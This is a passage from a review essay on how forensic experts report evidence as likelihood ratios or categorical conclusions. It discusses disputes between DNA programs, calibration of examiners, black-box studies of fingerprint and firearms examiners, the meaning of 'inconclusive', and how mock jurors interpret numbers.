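Disagreements between real experts can be far larger. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a US federal case in which two computer programs analysed the same DNA evidence. Both favoured the proposition that the defendant had not contributed to the sample, but STRmix gave an LR of 24, while TrueAllele gave LRs from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

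The difference could decide a case. Suppose other evidence had given a juror prior odds of 1,000 to 1 that the defendant contributed. An LR of 24 against his having contributed would reduce those odds to about 42 to 1, while an LR of 1.2 million against it would leave odds of 1,200 to 1 that he did not contribute.

Thompson compared the programs' results at each location on the DNA and traced the gap to fine differences in modelling, in their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and in the threshold below which an analyst ignores a signal. He also criticised an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used to assign LRs at some locations. Thompson had advised the prosecution, as he explains in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023), but he did not write a report or testify.

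Mark Perlin, who invented TrueAllele and owns the company that sells it, thought the threshold explained the whole difference. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in a *Commentary* on Thompson's article, pointed out that TrueAllele used 210 peaks in the DNA signal and STRmix only 24. When they lowered STRmix's threshold from 40 units to 10, its LR rose to 4.8 million, within the range TrueAllele had given.

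This is good evidence that the threshold mattered a great deal, but it gives less reason to trust the LRs themselves. Across the thresholds they tried, the LR from STRmix ranged from about 3 to 30.5 million. They write that more data gave more information, but the highest LR came from a threshold of 20 units and 38 peaks, and it fell to 4.8 million when a lower threshold let in 54 peaks. A juror who heard only one of these figures would have had no idea how much it depended on a software setting.

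The dispute extends beyond one company and its critic. *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* compares STRmix with another program, EuroForMix, on DNA mixtures from known contributors. Its examples include a two-person mixture for which STRmix's LR was more than 1,000 times as large as EuroForMix's, and another for which the reverse was true. Alice would want records like these for samples as weak as the one in the case, since programs that agree on plentiful DNA may disagree on traces. Thompson likewise called for tests on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

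### When the expert's number is the right one

Alice's LR can also equal Bert's. This happens if she shares all his probabilities for the findings and is sure that he will examine the prints and report his result without error. The two ridge patterns that both had an LR of 10,000 were an example, and the general proof is short.

Several patterns of ridge detail might lead Bert to report the same LR, which we can call r. For each such pattern, his LR is r because

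P(pattern | suspect's print) = r × P(pattern | someone else's print)

Now add up both sides over all the patterns that would lead him to report r. The sum on the left is the probability that he reports r if the print is the suspect's. The sum on the right is r times the probability that he reports r if it is someone else's. So

P(Bert reports r | suspect's print) ÷ P(Bert reports r | someone else's print) = r

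Since Alice shares Bert's probabilities, the ratio on the left is her LR for his report, as long as she is weighing the same two propositions.

van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, put the result in a sentence: "the LR of the LR is the LR". They use it as a definition of calibration, and *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* does the same for the logarithm of the LR. But the equation is automatically true under the probabilities that produced the LRs in the first place. Every coherent expert is calibrated by her own lights. To find out whether an expert is calibrated in a way that should matter to anyone else, van Leeuwen and Brümmer would replace those probabilities with the frequencies observed in independent tests, and check whether the equation still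 holds approximately.

Bert fails this check badly. If he were calibrated, any report of a billion or more would be at least a billion times as probable for a mated pair as for a non-mated one, so he would make such reports in at most one in a billion non-mated comparisons. With a mean of −12.5 and a variance of 25, he makes them in about one in 117,000.

Bert's numbers also have the wrong distribution for calibrated LRs. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer prove that if the logarithms of calibrated LRs are normally distributed for non-mated pairs, they must also be normally distributed for mated pairs, with the same variance and a mean of the same size and opposite sign. In natural logarithms, the mean for mated pairs must be half the variance. Given how much Bert's reports vary, his means in base-10 logarithms should be about 29 for mated pairs and −29 for non-mated pairs, but they are 8 and −12.5.

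They then turn the theorem into a recipe for correcting a set of scores. Applied to Bert's records, the recipe gives exactly the conversion Alice worked out: a billion becomes 10,000 and 100 million becomes about 4,500. In tests on about ten million pairs of speech recordings, it performed almost identically to the standard method, though van Leeuwen and Brümmer don't recommend it for scores that are far from normally distributed.

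This supports Morrison's proposal that laboratories test their LRs, since a laboratory can do Alice's conversion for her before it reports anything. A calibrated LR is then more convenient for her than a score or category she has to convert herself.

### Knowing more and judging better

Philosophers have written a lot about when to adopt somebody else's probabilities. Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes database experts, whom we defer to because they have more information, from analyst experts, whom we defer to because they are better at judging what the information supports.

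Bert is a database expert about the print, because he has seen the ridge detail and Alice hasn't. He isn't a database expert about the whole case, because he doesn't know about the alibi she has heard. She would therefore be wrong to adopt his posterior odds, which don't account for the alibi. But if he is also an analyst expert, she has reason to adopt his LR, which is his judgment of how much more probable the ridge detail is under one proposition than the other. She can then combine it with what she knows about the alibi. Hall's distinction thus supports a fairly good argument for reporting LRs, since an LR separates the evidence the examiner may be good at judging from the evidence he hasn't heard.

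The argument depends on Bert being an analyst expert, which his training doesn't establish. People can be very good at telling prints apart and poor at attaching probabilities to what they see. Bert is one of them if he says "a billion" when his record supports 10,000. Alice should rely on him to separate mated from non-mated prints but not copy his number.

According to *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, you will trust someone on a question if and only if you expect that person to be more accurate about it than you are. Test results are the obvious reason to expect this of a fingerprint examiner. Philosophers usually use other examples of experts one might defer to, and *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents, objective chances and one's own future opinions. A rule for deferring to a perfectly rational agent doesn't apply to an examiner who makes mistakes.

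Ward (2016) addresses the legal version of the question in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*. He distinguishes weak authority, where the expert's opinion is evidence for the court to weigh, from strong authority, where it replaces the court's own judgment, and argues that only weak authority is appropriate in law. A juror who considers an expert's record before adopting his LR is still treating him as a weak authority.

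### Are Alice's starting assumptions arbitrary?

They are, and Lund and Iyer call them placeholders, leaving the choice to each recipient. How much this matters depends on the report.

Alice's LR for "identification" depends mostly on the 10,052 comparisons in the Noblis table, but also on her prior, which adds one to each count. If she had added a half instead, her LR would have been about 386. A more suspicious juror, who starts as if she had already seen ten false identifications in 100 non-mated comparisons, would have an LR of about 160. That is less than half of Alice's, even though both accept the same data, because the data contain only six false identifications.

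The numerical report is harder for Alice to use. Bert says "a billion" or more so rarely for non-mated pairs that a test with a few thousand comparisons would probably contain no example. Unless the test is enormous, Alice's figure depends on her assumption that his reports follow a normal distribution far beyond the range of the data. Lund and Iyer had used the example of a fingerprint score of 37 to criticise experts for this kind of extrapolation, and Alice knows less about fingerprints than an expert does. A short list of categories largely avoids the problem because she can count how often each one occurs, but merging different findings into one category loses information.

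Bayes' rule also doesn't require Alice to start out sceptical. A juror who began with complete faith in fingerprint examiners could hear an LR of a billion, adopt it as her own, and still be coherent. Lund and Iyer mention jurors who would take an LR of 2 as strong evidence of guilt because it is above 1. The rule would even allow a juror to give weight to an expert's accent or clothes. This is why Lund and Iyer appeal to scientific reasoning as well as to logic, and ask recipients to start from doubt and let performance data persuade them. That advice is a premise separate from Bayes' rule, though most people would accept it. Their case for giving jurors test results depends on it much more than their neutrality about the reporting scale does.

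### Nobody on a jury calculates like this

Lund and Iyer agree that recipients are unlikely to carry out such calculations. They see Alice as a standard for how much weight a report deserves. She needn't update step by step, since Bayes' rule allows her to hear everything before forming an opinion. An ordinary juror can understand the simplest and most important part of her reasoning, which is that examiners said "identification" for 61 in 100 mated pairs and about 1 in 700 non-mated ones.

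Still, the objection limits the examples, which show only that an ideal juror could use any report. That is little help in deciding what to give real jurors, who may find some reports much easier to use than others. The objection limits the opposing argument too, because if jurors don't reason with Bayes' rule, the rule's form is a poor reason to insist that they hear an LR.

Lund and Iyer suggest presenting the test results in a spreadsheet attached to the report, with one row for each test and columns for the conditions and the outcome. The prosecution and the defence could each point out the rows they consider relevant. The expert would not summarise the results, because Lund and Iyer think that task is too subjective for any one person. Each side could also choose the rows that suit it, and the jury would have to judge between the selections.

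### Tests that do not match the case

In the examples, Alice accepts that the tests resemble the case, but in practice she would often have doubts. For instance, the Noblis figures pool the work of many examiners. If a few of them made most of the false identifications, the LR for an identification by Bert depends on whether he is more like those few or the rest.

Biedermann (2025), in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, takes this point furthest. He accepts that more testing is necessary but argues that testing alone can't establish how accurate a particular report is. A test gives the proportion of correct answers over many comparisons, but a court has to decide about one. Someone must also judge whether the case falls within the conditions the tests covered.

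Alice's reasoning already accounts for part of this. If her prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the examiner reports an "identification" with an LR of 358, there is still about a 74% probability that somebody else left the print, even though examiners made false identifications in only about one in 700 non-mated comparisons. The accuracy of an individual report depends on more than test data, as Biedermann says. It also depends on the other evidence, which Alice includes in her prior odds.

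The range of conditions is harder to deal with. Suppose Bert's laboratory has tested him on equal numbers of clear and smudged marks. He reports an LR of 100 at these rates:

| Marks | Mated comparisons | Non-mated comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 16% | 0.04% | 400 |
| Smudged | 4% | 0.16% | 25 |
| All | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |

His reports of 100 are perfectly calibrated over all the marks. But if Alice learns that the mark on the doorknob was smudged, her LR should be 25. She could find this out if the data had a separate row for each test, and if the laboratory had recorded the quality of the marks and run enough tests on smudged ones. Each further condition, such as the type of surface or the examiner's experience, leaves her with fewer tests to count.

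Tests may also leave out some kinds of mistake. If Alice thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that a mix-up of samples would produce an "identification" of an innocent person, and the Noblis tests did not cover such mix-ups, her LR falls from 358 to about 90. The 1 in 200 is her own estimate, and more tests of the same kind would not improve it. Lund and Iyer accept that whether a test represents the case is a personal judgment. They think experts can help by explaining which features of a case affect how examiners perform. Alice would have to rely on Bert's expertise for this, though she could check some of his explanation against the records.

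## 2023 to 2026: how much evidence a categorical conclusion carries

A juror who knows an examiner's record can work out an LR for any kind of report, but some reports leave her less to work with than others. Suppose that a fingerprint comparison has four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Outcome | If the suspect left the print | If someone else did | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 |
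| B | 0.30 | 0.045 | 6.7 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The examiner could replace the four LRs with four different words, and a juror who has this table would lose no information, because she could look up the LR for each word. That may change if two outcomes share a word. If the laboratory reports both A and B as "identification", the probability of that report is 0.80 if the suspect left the print and 0.05 if someone else did, so its LR is 16.

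Suppose a juror has even prior odds and will treat the print as the suspect's only if she is at least 90% sure. If she hears which outcome occurred, she is 99% sure after A and 87% sure after B, so she treats the print as the suspect's only after A. If she hears only "identification" for either outcome, she is 94% sure and treats it as the suspect's in both cases, so merging the outcomes changes her decision after B.

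This makes her worse off on average. A threshold of 90% means she thinks a false attribution is nine times as bad as a missed one. If a missed attribution counts as a loss of 1, her expected loss with the full report is half of (0.5 + 9 × 0.005), or about 0.27. With the merged report it is half of (0.2 + 9 × 0.05), or about 0.33.

A juror who needs to be 96% sure would stop acting on the word and would miss the strong evidence in A. One who needs to be only 80% sure would act on both A and B under either system, so the merger wouldn't change her decisions. The laboratory can't know which of these jurors will hear its report.

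### The same report in finer detail

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this result in the early 1950s, and Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information leads to the same conclusion here. Someone who receives the finer report can always ignore the extra distinctions and act as she would have on the coarser one. Her best decisions with the finer report are therefore at least as good on average, whatever her prior odds and losses. This assumes that she knows how often each report occurs under each proposition, and that the extra detail requires no extra money or effort from her.

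An examiner's LR does not necessarily give a juror more information than her "identification", even though its scale is finer. It would if she first settled on a number and then converted it into a word by a fixed rule. *The Utility of Expanded Conclusion Scales During Latent Print Examinations* describes a similar process, in which an examiner builds up an internal strength of evidence and loses information when she translates it into one of three conclusions.

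But nobody else can observe that internal strength. When a laboratory asks the examiner for a number, she has to make a new judgment, and she may be worse at it. Suppose she says "identification" in 60% of mated comparisons and 0.15% of non-mated ones, which gives the word an LR of 400. When asked for a number, she answers "10,000" in 60% of mated comparisons and 0.6% of non-mated ones, so that answer has an LR of only 100. Neither report is a coarser version of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them, and only tests can show which is more useful.

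Examiners change their behaviour when the reporting scale changes. *Validating strength-of-support conclusion scales for fingerprint, footwear, and toolmark impressions* (2022) compares traditional categories with categories that express support for a proposition. Busey and Coon (2023), in *Not all identification conclusions are equal*, reanalyse an experiment of this kind with 66 fingerprint examiners and 60 pairs of prints. Examiners moved their thresholds when they had more categories, and they used "extremely strong support for common source" less often than "identification".

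The experiment can't show which scale is best, because examiners made far too few serious mistakes to compare how often they occur with each scale. On non-mated pairs, examiners made four identifications with the three-category scale and two with a five-category version, and they chose "extremely strong support for common source" once.

### Counting examiners' answers

Researchers have had more success measuring how much evidence the existing categories carry. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 firearms examiners from US crime laboratories. The cartridge cases came from 28 used pistols, half Berettas and half Hi-Points. Each examiner received eight sets by post, and each set contained three cases from one gun and a fourth that might or might not have come from it. The last column below shows the ratio between the rates for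 same-gun and different-gun sets.

| Conclusion | Mated comparisons (911) | Non-mated comparisons (900) | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 | 168 |
| Inconclusive | 59 | 323 | 1/5.5 |
| Elimination | 1 | 572 | 1/579 |

Guyll and colleagues published a slightly different LR for an identification, 177. Because answers from the same examiner are not independent, they drew 10,000 random samples from their data, with replacement, and took the median ratio. Their 95% interval runs from 71 to more than 1,000. The study had only five false identifications, so one or two more would have changed the ratio considerably.

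They also suggested that an "initially unbiased" juror should start from even odds, which makes her posterior odds equal the LR. Guyll testified to this effect in a Washington homicide case, putting the probability that the suspect's gun had fired the cartridge case at 99.4% after an identification. In *Commentary on Guyll et al. (2023)*, Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2023) object that even odds are far from neutral. For example, someone who knows nothing about your birthday should not assume a 50% chance that you share it with George Washington.

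If 100 guns could equally well have fired the cartridge case, the same LR gives a probability of 64%. With 1,000 guns it gives 15%, and with 10,000 it gives 1.7%. Rosenblum was a paid expert for the defence and Guyll for the prosecution in the same case, but the arithmetic is right.

Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, applied the same division to published tests in five fields. In the tests on bullets, for example, examiners said "identification" in 1,076 of 1,429 mated comparisons and 20 of 2,891 non-mated ones. These rates are about 75% and 0.7%, so the LR is 109.

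| What examiners compared | LR for identification | LR for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstain patterns (type of pattern) | 6 | 1/4 |
| Handwriting | 17 | 1/28 |
| Cartridge cases | 81 | 1/28 |
| Bullets | 109 | 1/12 |
| Footwear marks | 113 | 1/7 |
| Fingerprints | 376 | 1/11 |

The strongest conclusion on the scale is therefore about 60 times stronger as evidence when it comes from a fingerprint examiner than when it comes from a bloodstain analyst, but a juror who knows only the wording of the conclusion cannot tell this. The fingerprint figure, which comes from the Noblis study, differs from the ratio of 418 in Lund and Iyer's table because Ypma counted a different set of comparisons.

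The bullets also provide a real example of merging. Firearms examiners use three grades of inconclusive. A means some agreement between the individual marks, B means neither agreement nor disagreement, and C means some disagreement. In Ypma's figures, their LRs are about 1, 1/3 and 1/10. An elimination has an LR of 1/12, so C is nearly as strong as an elimination, while A has no evidential value. If the laboratory reports all three as "inconclusive", the LR is about 1/3 for each.

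Warren, Handley and Sheets (2025) also work from raw counts, pooled over examiners and test items. They add a starting count to each category, much as Alice added one. They apply the method to fingerprints, firearms, bloodstains, footwear and handwriting. They judge a scale by its log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises LRs that support the wrong proposition, and penalises stronger ones more heavily. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always reports an LR of 1 scores 1. In the example with outcomes A to D, the full report scores 0.44 and the merged one 0.46. The merger therefore loses a little information on this measure, even though it changes one juror's decision in a sizeable share of cases.

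Ypma asks readers to treat his LRs as rough estimates. Several of the studies used non-mated pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart, and the studies did not have a second examiner check conclusions, as laboratories often do. For both reasons, an identification in casework could be stronger evidence than his figures suggest.

The LR could also overstate the evidence. Ypma points out that if examiners made all their false identifications on the hardest 1% of non-mated pairs, the LR for pairs like those would be 100 times lower, falling from 376 to about 4 for fingerprints. This matters most when the police found the suspect by searching a large database, because such a search picks out the people whose prints look most like the mark.

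### Identifications of unequal strength

A simple count gives every identification in a study the same LR. Busey and Coon wanted to separate strong identifications from weak ones. They had no measurements of the prints, so they used how much examiners agreed on each pair.

Their method, an ordered probit model, assumes that each examiner ends a comparison at some point on a hidden scale, which runs from support for different sources to support for a common source. For each pair, the examiners' positions follow a normal distribution. Two thresholds divide the scale into exclusion, inconclusive and identification. Busey and Coon set these at 1.5 and 4.5, which only fixes the units. They then estimate the mean and spread for each pair that best reproduce the examiners' answers.

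To get LRs, they add up the curves for all the mated pairs, do the same for the non-mated pairs, and rescale each total so that the area under it is 1. The LR for a pair is the height of the mated curve divided by the height of the non-mated curve at that pair's mean.

For one mated pair in the 60-pair experiment, 28 of the examiners who used the traditional scale said "identification", 15 said "inconclusive" and three said "exclusion". The pair's mean was 4.59, just above the threshold for an identification, and its LR was 7.7. Another pair, which every examiner identified, had an LR of about 118,000. Across the pairs that most examiners identified, the LRs ranged from about 10 to 100,000. In the Noblis data, where Busey and Coon could use 491 pairs, the range was 49 to 22,414.

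The top of these ranges is unreliable. When Busey and Coon replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, no LR in either dataset exceeded 1,100, and the LRs for the clearest prints fell by a factor of 20 or more. They still conclude that the results are fairly insensitive to their assumptions. When examiners are unanimous, the data don't limit how high the mean can be, so the LR depends on the prior distribution. Busey and Coon think the true value for very clear prints is probably much higher than the model's estimate.

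The model can also produce a higher LR when answers conflict. The pair with an LR of 22,414 had 33 identifications and two exclusions, while a pair with 28 identifications and no other answers had an LR of 12,571. Fitting the two exclusions requires a wide curve, and its mean must be higher to keep most of the curve above the threshold.

The LR of 7.7 for the divided pair describes the impression of a single examiner at the average position for that pair, and it is a reasonable estimate of how weak a borderline identification can be. The panel's 28 identifications out of 46 are stronger evidence when taken together, because no non-mated pair in that experiment received more than one identification on the traditional scale. A juror who heard the whole panel's answers would have very good reason to believe that the prints matched, but a court normally hears from one or two examiners and doesn't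 learn how many others would have disagreed.

Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, applied the model to tests of 173 firearms examiners. Among the pairs that most examiners identified, the LRs ranged from 5 to over 100,000 for bullets and from 8 to about 800 for cartridge cases. Dividing the overall rates gave LRs of 97 for bullets and 92 for cartridge cases, close to Ypma's 109 and 81, which come from an earlier report on the same tests.

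Aggadi and colleagues conclude that the language of the firearms scale may overstate the evidence by more than five orders of magnitude. This figure comes from comparing their weakest identifications with "extremely strong support", the phrase that a draft US standard associates with an identification. On a scale used for DNA, that phrase would mean an LR of more than a million. For an average identification, with an LR of about 100, the gap is four orders of magnitude, although an examiner who says "identification" has not stated any LR. Coon and Busey report a similar result for palmprints and describe the value of majority identifications as "surprisingly low".

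Statistical models that work from the marks themselves give much larger LRs. In one study that Aggadi and colleagues cite, they ranged from 10,000 to 10 billion for bullets and cartridge cases. Aggadi and colleagues explain that their method measures the value of an examiner's observations, and the marks may contain more evidence than examiners can extract. This is a good argument for developing such models. But a juror who hears a model's LR still has to allow for laboratory mistakes, which can easily be more common than one in 10 billion.

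### Other examiners' answers

Morrison, who favours LRs, welcomed these methods in 2025 as a possible first step towards LRs in fields that still use categories. But he argued that neither Aggadi and colleagues' method nor Warren and colleagues' was suitable for calculating an LR to present in a case.

Morrison's main objection is to pooling results from different examiners, because the witness may be much better or worse than the average examiner. The Noblis figures have the same problem. No examiner has time to complete thousands of tests in advance, so Morrison proposes starting with the pooled results and updating them with the witness's own.

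Suppose the pooled data justify treating a new examiner as if she had already made 300 identifications in 500 mated tests and one in 500 non-mated tests. Her "identification" then has an LR of 300. If she goes on to make 60 identifications in 100 mated tests and two in 100 non-mated tests, the LR falls to (360/600) ÷ (3/600), or 120. If she had made no false identifications, it would have risen to 360. The more alike examiners are in performance, the more imaginary tests she should start with, and the more tests of her own it takes to change the LR substantially.

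No examiner could take enough tests to cover every combination of conditions, such as the amount of ridge detail in the mark or the type of firing pin. Morrison therefore also suggests a statistical model with terms for the examiner, for the conditions, and for how particular examiners perform under particular conditions. The model could estimate an examiner's performance on smudged marks from her results on clear ones and other examiners' results on smudged ones.

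His last objection is that examiners in these studies knew they were taking a test. Scurich and colleagues hid test items among firearms examiners' ordinary casework and found that examiners said "inconclusive" substantially more often when they realised an item was a test. If examiners are more cautious in tests, they may make more false identifications in casework than the studies suggest. Morrison would use only hidden tests, and discard the results whenever an examiner noticed the test. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) goes further and reports grave design flaws in every black-box study it reviewed.

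Both groups published replies to Morrison. Busey and Coon had already partly defended the fingerprint data by noting that 85% of the Noblis participants thought the comparisons were about as difficult as casework. That is some evidence that the test conditions resembled casework, but it doesn't show that examiners behave the same way when they know someone is checking.

The objection to pooling is weaker for a juror than for a laboratory. Suppose all examiners identify 60% of mated pairs, but half of them also identify 0.1% of non-mated pairs and the other half 0.5%. An identification has an LR of 600 if it comes from the better group and 120 if it comes from the worse. A juror who has no idea which group the witness belongs to should average the two error rates, which gives 0.3% and an LR of 200, the same as the pooled figure. That figure becomes wrong once she learns something about the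 witness, and a laboratory that has the witness's own results has little excuse for withholding them.

Morrison also points out that a laboratory cannot simply replace the word "identification" with one of Aggadi and colleagues' LRs, because those LRs depend on where a pair lies on the hidden scale. Aggadi and colleagues propose showing the examiner six benchmark sets and having her place the case among them. They haven't tested this step. She would be making a new kind of judgment, which would need its own validation data.

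Biedermann, in *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, objects to calculating an LR for the word at all, because this ignores how rare the features in the case are. An "identification" based on very unusual marks gets the same LR as one based on common marks. He prefers a formula that William Thompson, Taroni and Aitken published in 2003, which uses both the rarity of the features and the chance that the examiner wrongly reports a correspondence. If an examiner is certain to report a true correspondence, it is

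LR = 1 / [rarity + false positive probability × (1 − rarity)]

Suppose the false positive probability is 1 in 1,000. If one source in 100 has the features, the LR is about 91, and if one in 10,000 has them, it is about 909. The LR cannot exceed 1,000, however rare the features are. Biedermann is therefore right that an LR for the word alone can discard useful information, especially when the features are fairly common. But for very rare features, almost all the uncertainty comes from the chance of a mistake, which only tests of examiners can measure. In fields like fingerprints and firearms, the rarity of the features is also often hard to determine.

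### When "inconclusive" is evidence

Lund and Iyer's example of an "inconclusive" that is evidence of different guns comes from a 2014 Ames Laboratory study, in which 218 examiners compared cartridge cases from new pistols of a single model. The examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 same-gun comparisons and 735 of 2,180 different-gun comparisons, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1/33.

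Suppose other evidence has led a juror to put the odds that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge case at 10 to 1. If she accepts these rates, an "inconclusive" should reduce her probability from 91% to 23%. A juror who took "inconclusive" to mean that the comparison favored neither side would stay at 91%.

Guyll and colleagues suggest that firearms examiners use "inconclusive" this way because disagreement between marks is harder to interpret than agreement. Examiners assume that each gun leaves unique marks, so sufficient agreement justifies an identification. But wear, dirt or different ammunition can make the same gun leave different marks, so some laboratories forbid eliminations based on these marks alone. In their study, 18% of the examiners never made an elimination, answering "inconclusive" for every non-mated comparison and "identification" for every mated one.

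For those examiners, "inconclusive" meant the same as "elimination". They probably supplied about half of the study's 323 non-mated inconclusives, since each examiner had about four non-mated comparisons. Without them, the LR for an "inconclusive" would be roughly 1/3 instead of 1/5.5. Morrison's objection to pooling is strong here, because a juror could learn a lot by asking whether the witness ever eliminates a gun.

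The LR also depends on the type of gun. An "inconclusive" had an LR of about 1/3 for the Berettas and 1/56 for the HiPoints, although the HiPoint figure depends on only three mated inconclusives. HiPoints leave many parallel lines that make agreement easy to confirm, so failing to find agreement is stronger evidence of different guns.

Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers when they calculate error rates. In the Ames study, examiners made false identifications in 1% of non-mated comparisons, but they correctly eliminated the gun in only 65%. Leaving out the inconclusives hides this low elimination rate. Guyll and colleagues imagine one technique that identifies all of 100 mated pairs, and another that identifies one and is inconclusive about the other 99. Both techniques have an error rate of zero if inconclusives are left out.

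Itiel Dror and Scurich proposed treating some inconclusives as errors, by including "inconclusive" among the correct answers to a test. Scurich and John developed this into a method for scoring examiners on three kinds of evidence. In a 2024 reply to their critics, they cite a Ruger pistol whose smooth metal surfaces left few if any reproducible marks on its cartridge cases. They argue that such evidence is inconclusive, and that a test should measure whether examiners recognise this. They accept that categories may not be ideal, but want to evaluate examiners as they currently work.

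Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2024), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Ignoring Axiomatic Principles*, reply that a cartridge case either came from the suspect's gun or did not, so "inconclusive" describes only the examiner's knowledge. They don't deny that examiners give this answer or that researchers can usefully count it. But they want examiners to stop using all three categories and report only the value of their findings, because they think examiners should not give opinions about the source at all.

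Biedermann and Kotsoglou are right that a juror deciding between two propositions needs only the rate of inconclusives under each to form her LR. She doesn't have to decide whether an inconclusive was a mistake. Swofford, Lund, Iyer and colleagues argued in 2024 that courts should see the full table of results because reducing it to error rates discards information. Examiners don't have to abandon the categories, though, because a juror with the table can use them.

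Scurich and John are right that the condition of the evidence matters, but it doesn't have to be a third answer to the question of source. Suppose one cartridge case in ten has no usable marks, whichever gun fired it, and examiners always call these inconclusive. If they follow the Ames rates for the rest, they will say "inconclusive" in about 11% of mated comparisons and 40% of non-mated ones, so the LR rises from 1/33 to about 1/4. A juror who learns that the cartridge case had no usable marks should use an LR of 1, and one who learns that it had plenty should use 1/33. The examiner can easily give the juror this information by stating why the comparison was inconclusive.

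## 2013 to 2026: what jurors understand from numbers, words and test results

If Bayes' rule does not determine which kind of report an expert should give, the choice depends partly on how real jurors interpret each kind. Psychologists study this with mock jurors, who read about a case, learn what an expert reported, and say how probable it is that the defendant is guilty or that the trace came from him.

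*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers of this kind. A key measure is the effective LR, a participant's odds after hearing the expert divided by their odds before. Someone whose odds rise from 1:10 to 1:1 has an effective LR of 10, whatever number the expert gave. Effective LRs are usually far smaller than the expert's. When the expert's LR was a million, the median effective LR was often below 10.

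### Are jurors too cautious?

Lawyers have worried since 1970 that jurors give forensic evidence too little weight. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson gave two reasons to doubt the early experiments that seemed to confirm this worry in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (2013). Many of the experiments compared mock jurors with a Bayesian who assumed that laboratories never make mistakes, which the participants may not have believed. Some also had participants give probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who answers in whole numbers and avoids 0 and 100 can move at most from 1% to 99%, an effective LR of 9,801, so they cannot express an LR of a million.

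Their own two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people from a county jury pool, used DNA evidence and varied the chance that the laboratory would report a match by mistake. On average, the participants' judgments fitted Bayes' rule fairly well, but they gave the DNA too much weight when a mistaken report was much more likely than a coincidental match. They heard match probabilities rather than LRs, but jurors could easily make the same error with an LR that leaves out laboratory mistakes.

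Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested LRs directly by asking 541 American adults, recruited online, to read about a sexual assault. The victim could not identify the defendant, who had a plausible alibi, and only 3.6% of participants would have convicted him at first. Participants then read that an expert had linked him to the victim's bathroom by DNA or by a shoeprint. The expert gave a match probability, an LR or a phrase such as "very strong support", and the strength of the evidence was equivalent to an LR of either 100 or a million. The conviction rate rose to 24% with DNA and 10% with the shoeprint. When the DNA and shoeprint cases were combined, verdicts differed between the two strengths only among participants given match probabilities.

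About half the participants gave their before-and-after judgments by ticking one of 17 steps between "impossible" and "certain", most of them a factor of ten apart. They treated evidence that the expert put at a million as if its LR were about 100, and evidence that he put at 100 as if it were about 10. The others typed in odds, and their median effective LR was 1.5. Thompson and Newman suspect that people find it hard to think up large numbers. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people who tick a step choose a rough position on the scale and pay little attention to the numbers. If so, a scale that went up to a billion would have produced larger effective LRs even though participants understood the evidence no better.

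Thompson and Newman also asked each participant how likely it was that a coincidence (*c*), a laboratory error (*e*) or a frame-up (*f*) would incriminate an innocent man. From the answers they calculated the LR that the participant ought to have used:

LR = 1 / [f + c(1 − f) + e(1 − c)(1 − f)]

Someone who puts the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in a million, and the chances of an error and a frame-up at 1 in 1,000 each, should treat the expert's LR of 1 million as about 500. This is close to what Lund and Iyer mean by the recipient's own LR. By this standard, participants who ticked a step gave the DNA evidence about the right weight but gave the shoeprint about 30 times too little. Those who typed odds gave both far too little weight, with a median of 1.5 when their own estimates implied 98. Some of the caution in these experiments is therefore a reasonable allowance for mistakes,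 but that allowance doesn't explain the shoeprint result.

### Mistaking the LR for the odds

Thompson and Newman then asked participants which of several statements correctly interpreted the expert's evidence. One was that the DNA was a million times more likely to have come from the defendant than from a random person. This treats an LR as posterior odds, the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy. Among participants who had heard an LR, 91% accepted this statement, or the equivalent one with 100 in place of a million or about the shoeprint, compared with 57% of those who had heard a match probability and 18% of those who had heard words. On average, participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

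Of the people who accepted this statement or a similar one, but did not also dismiss the evidence because other people could match, 32% voted guilty, compared with 15% of those who made neither mistake. This doesn't prove that the misunderstanding caused the guilty votes, since someone already convinced of the defendant's guilt may agree more readily with any strong statement against him.

The confusion is probably less common than the 91% suggests. The false statement is worded almost like the expert's own, and Morrison and colleagues think many participants may have missed the difference. The statement is also ambiguous, because it is true if "a random person" means one particular stranger who was as likely a source as the defendant beforehand, but false if it means everybody else put together. Results also depend heavily on how researchers test for the fallacy. Only 26% of Thompson and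 Newman's participants who heard the evidence described in words accepted at least one of two fallacious statements, but in a 2021 experiment by Bali, Martire and Edmond, 84% of such participants failed to reject one.

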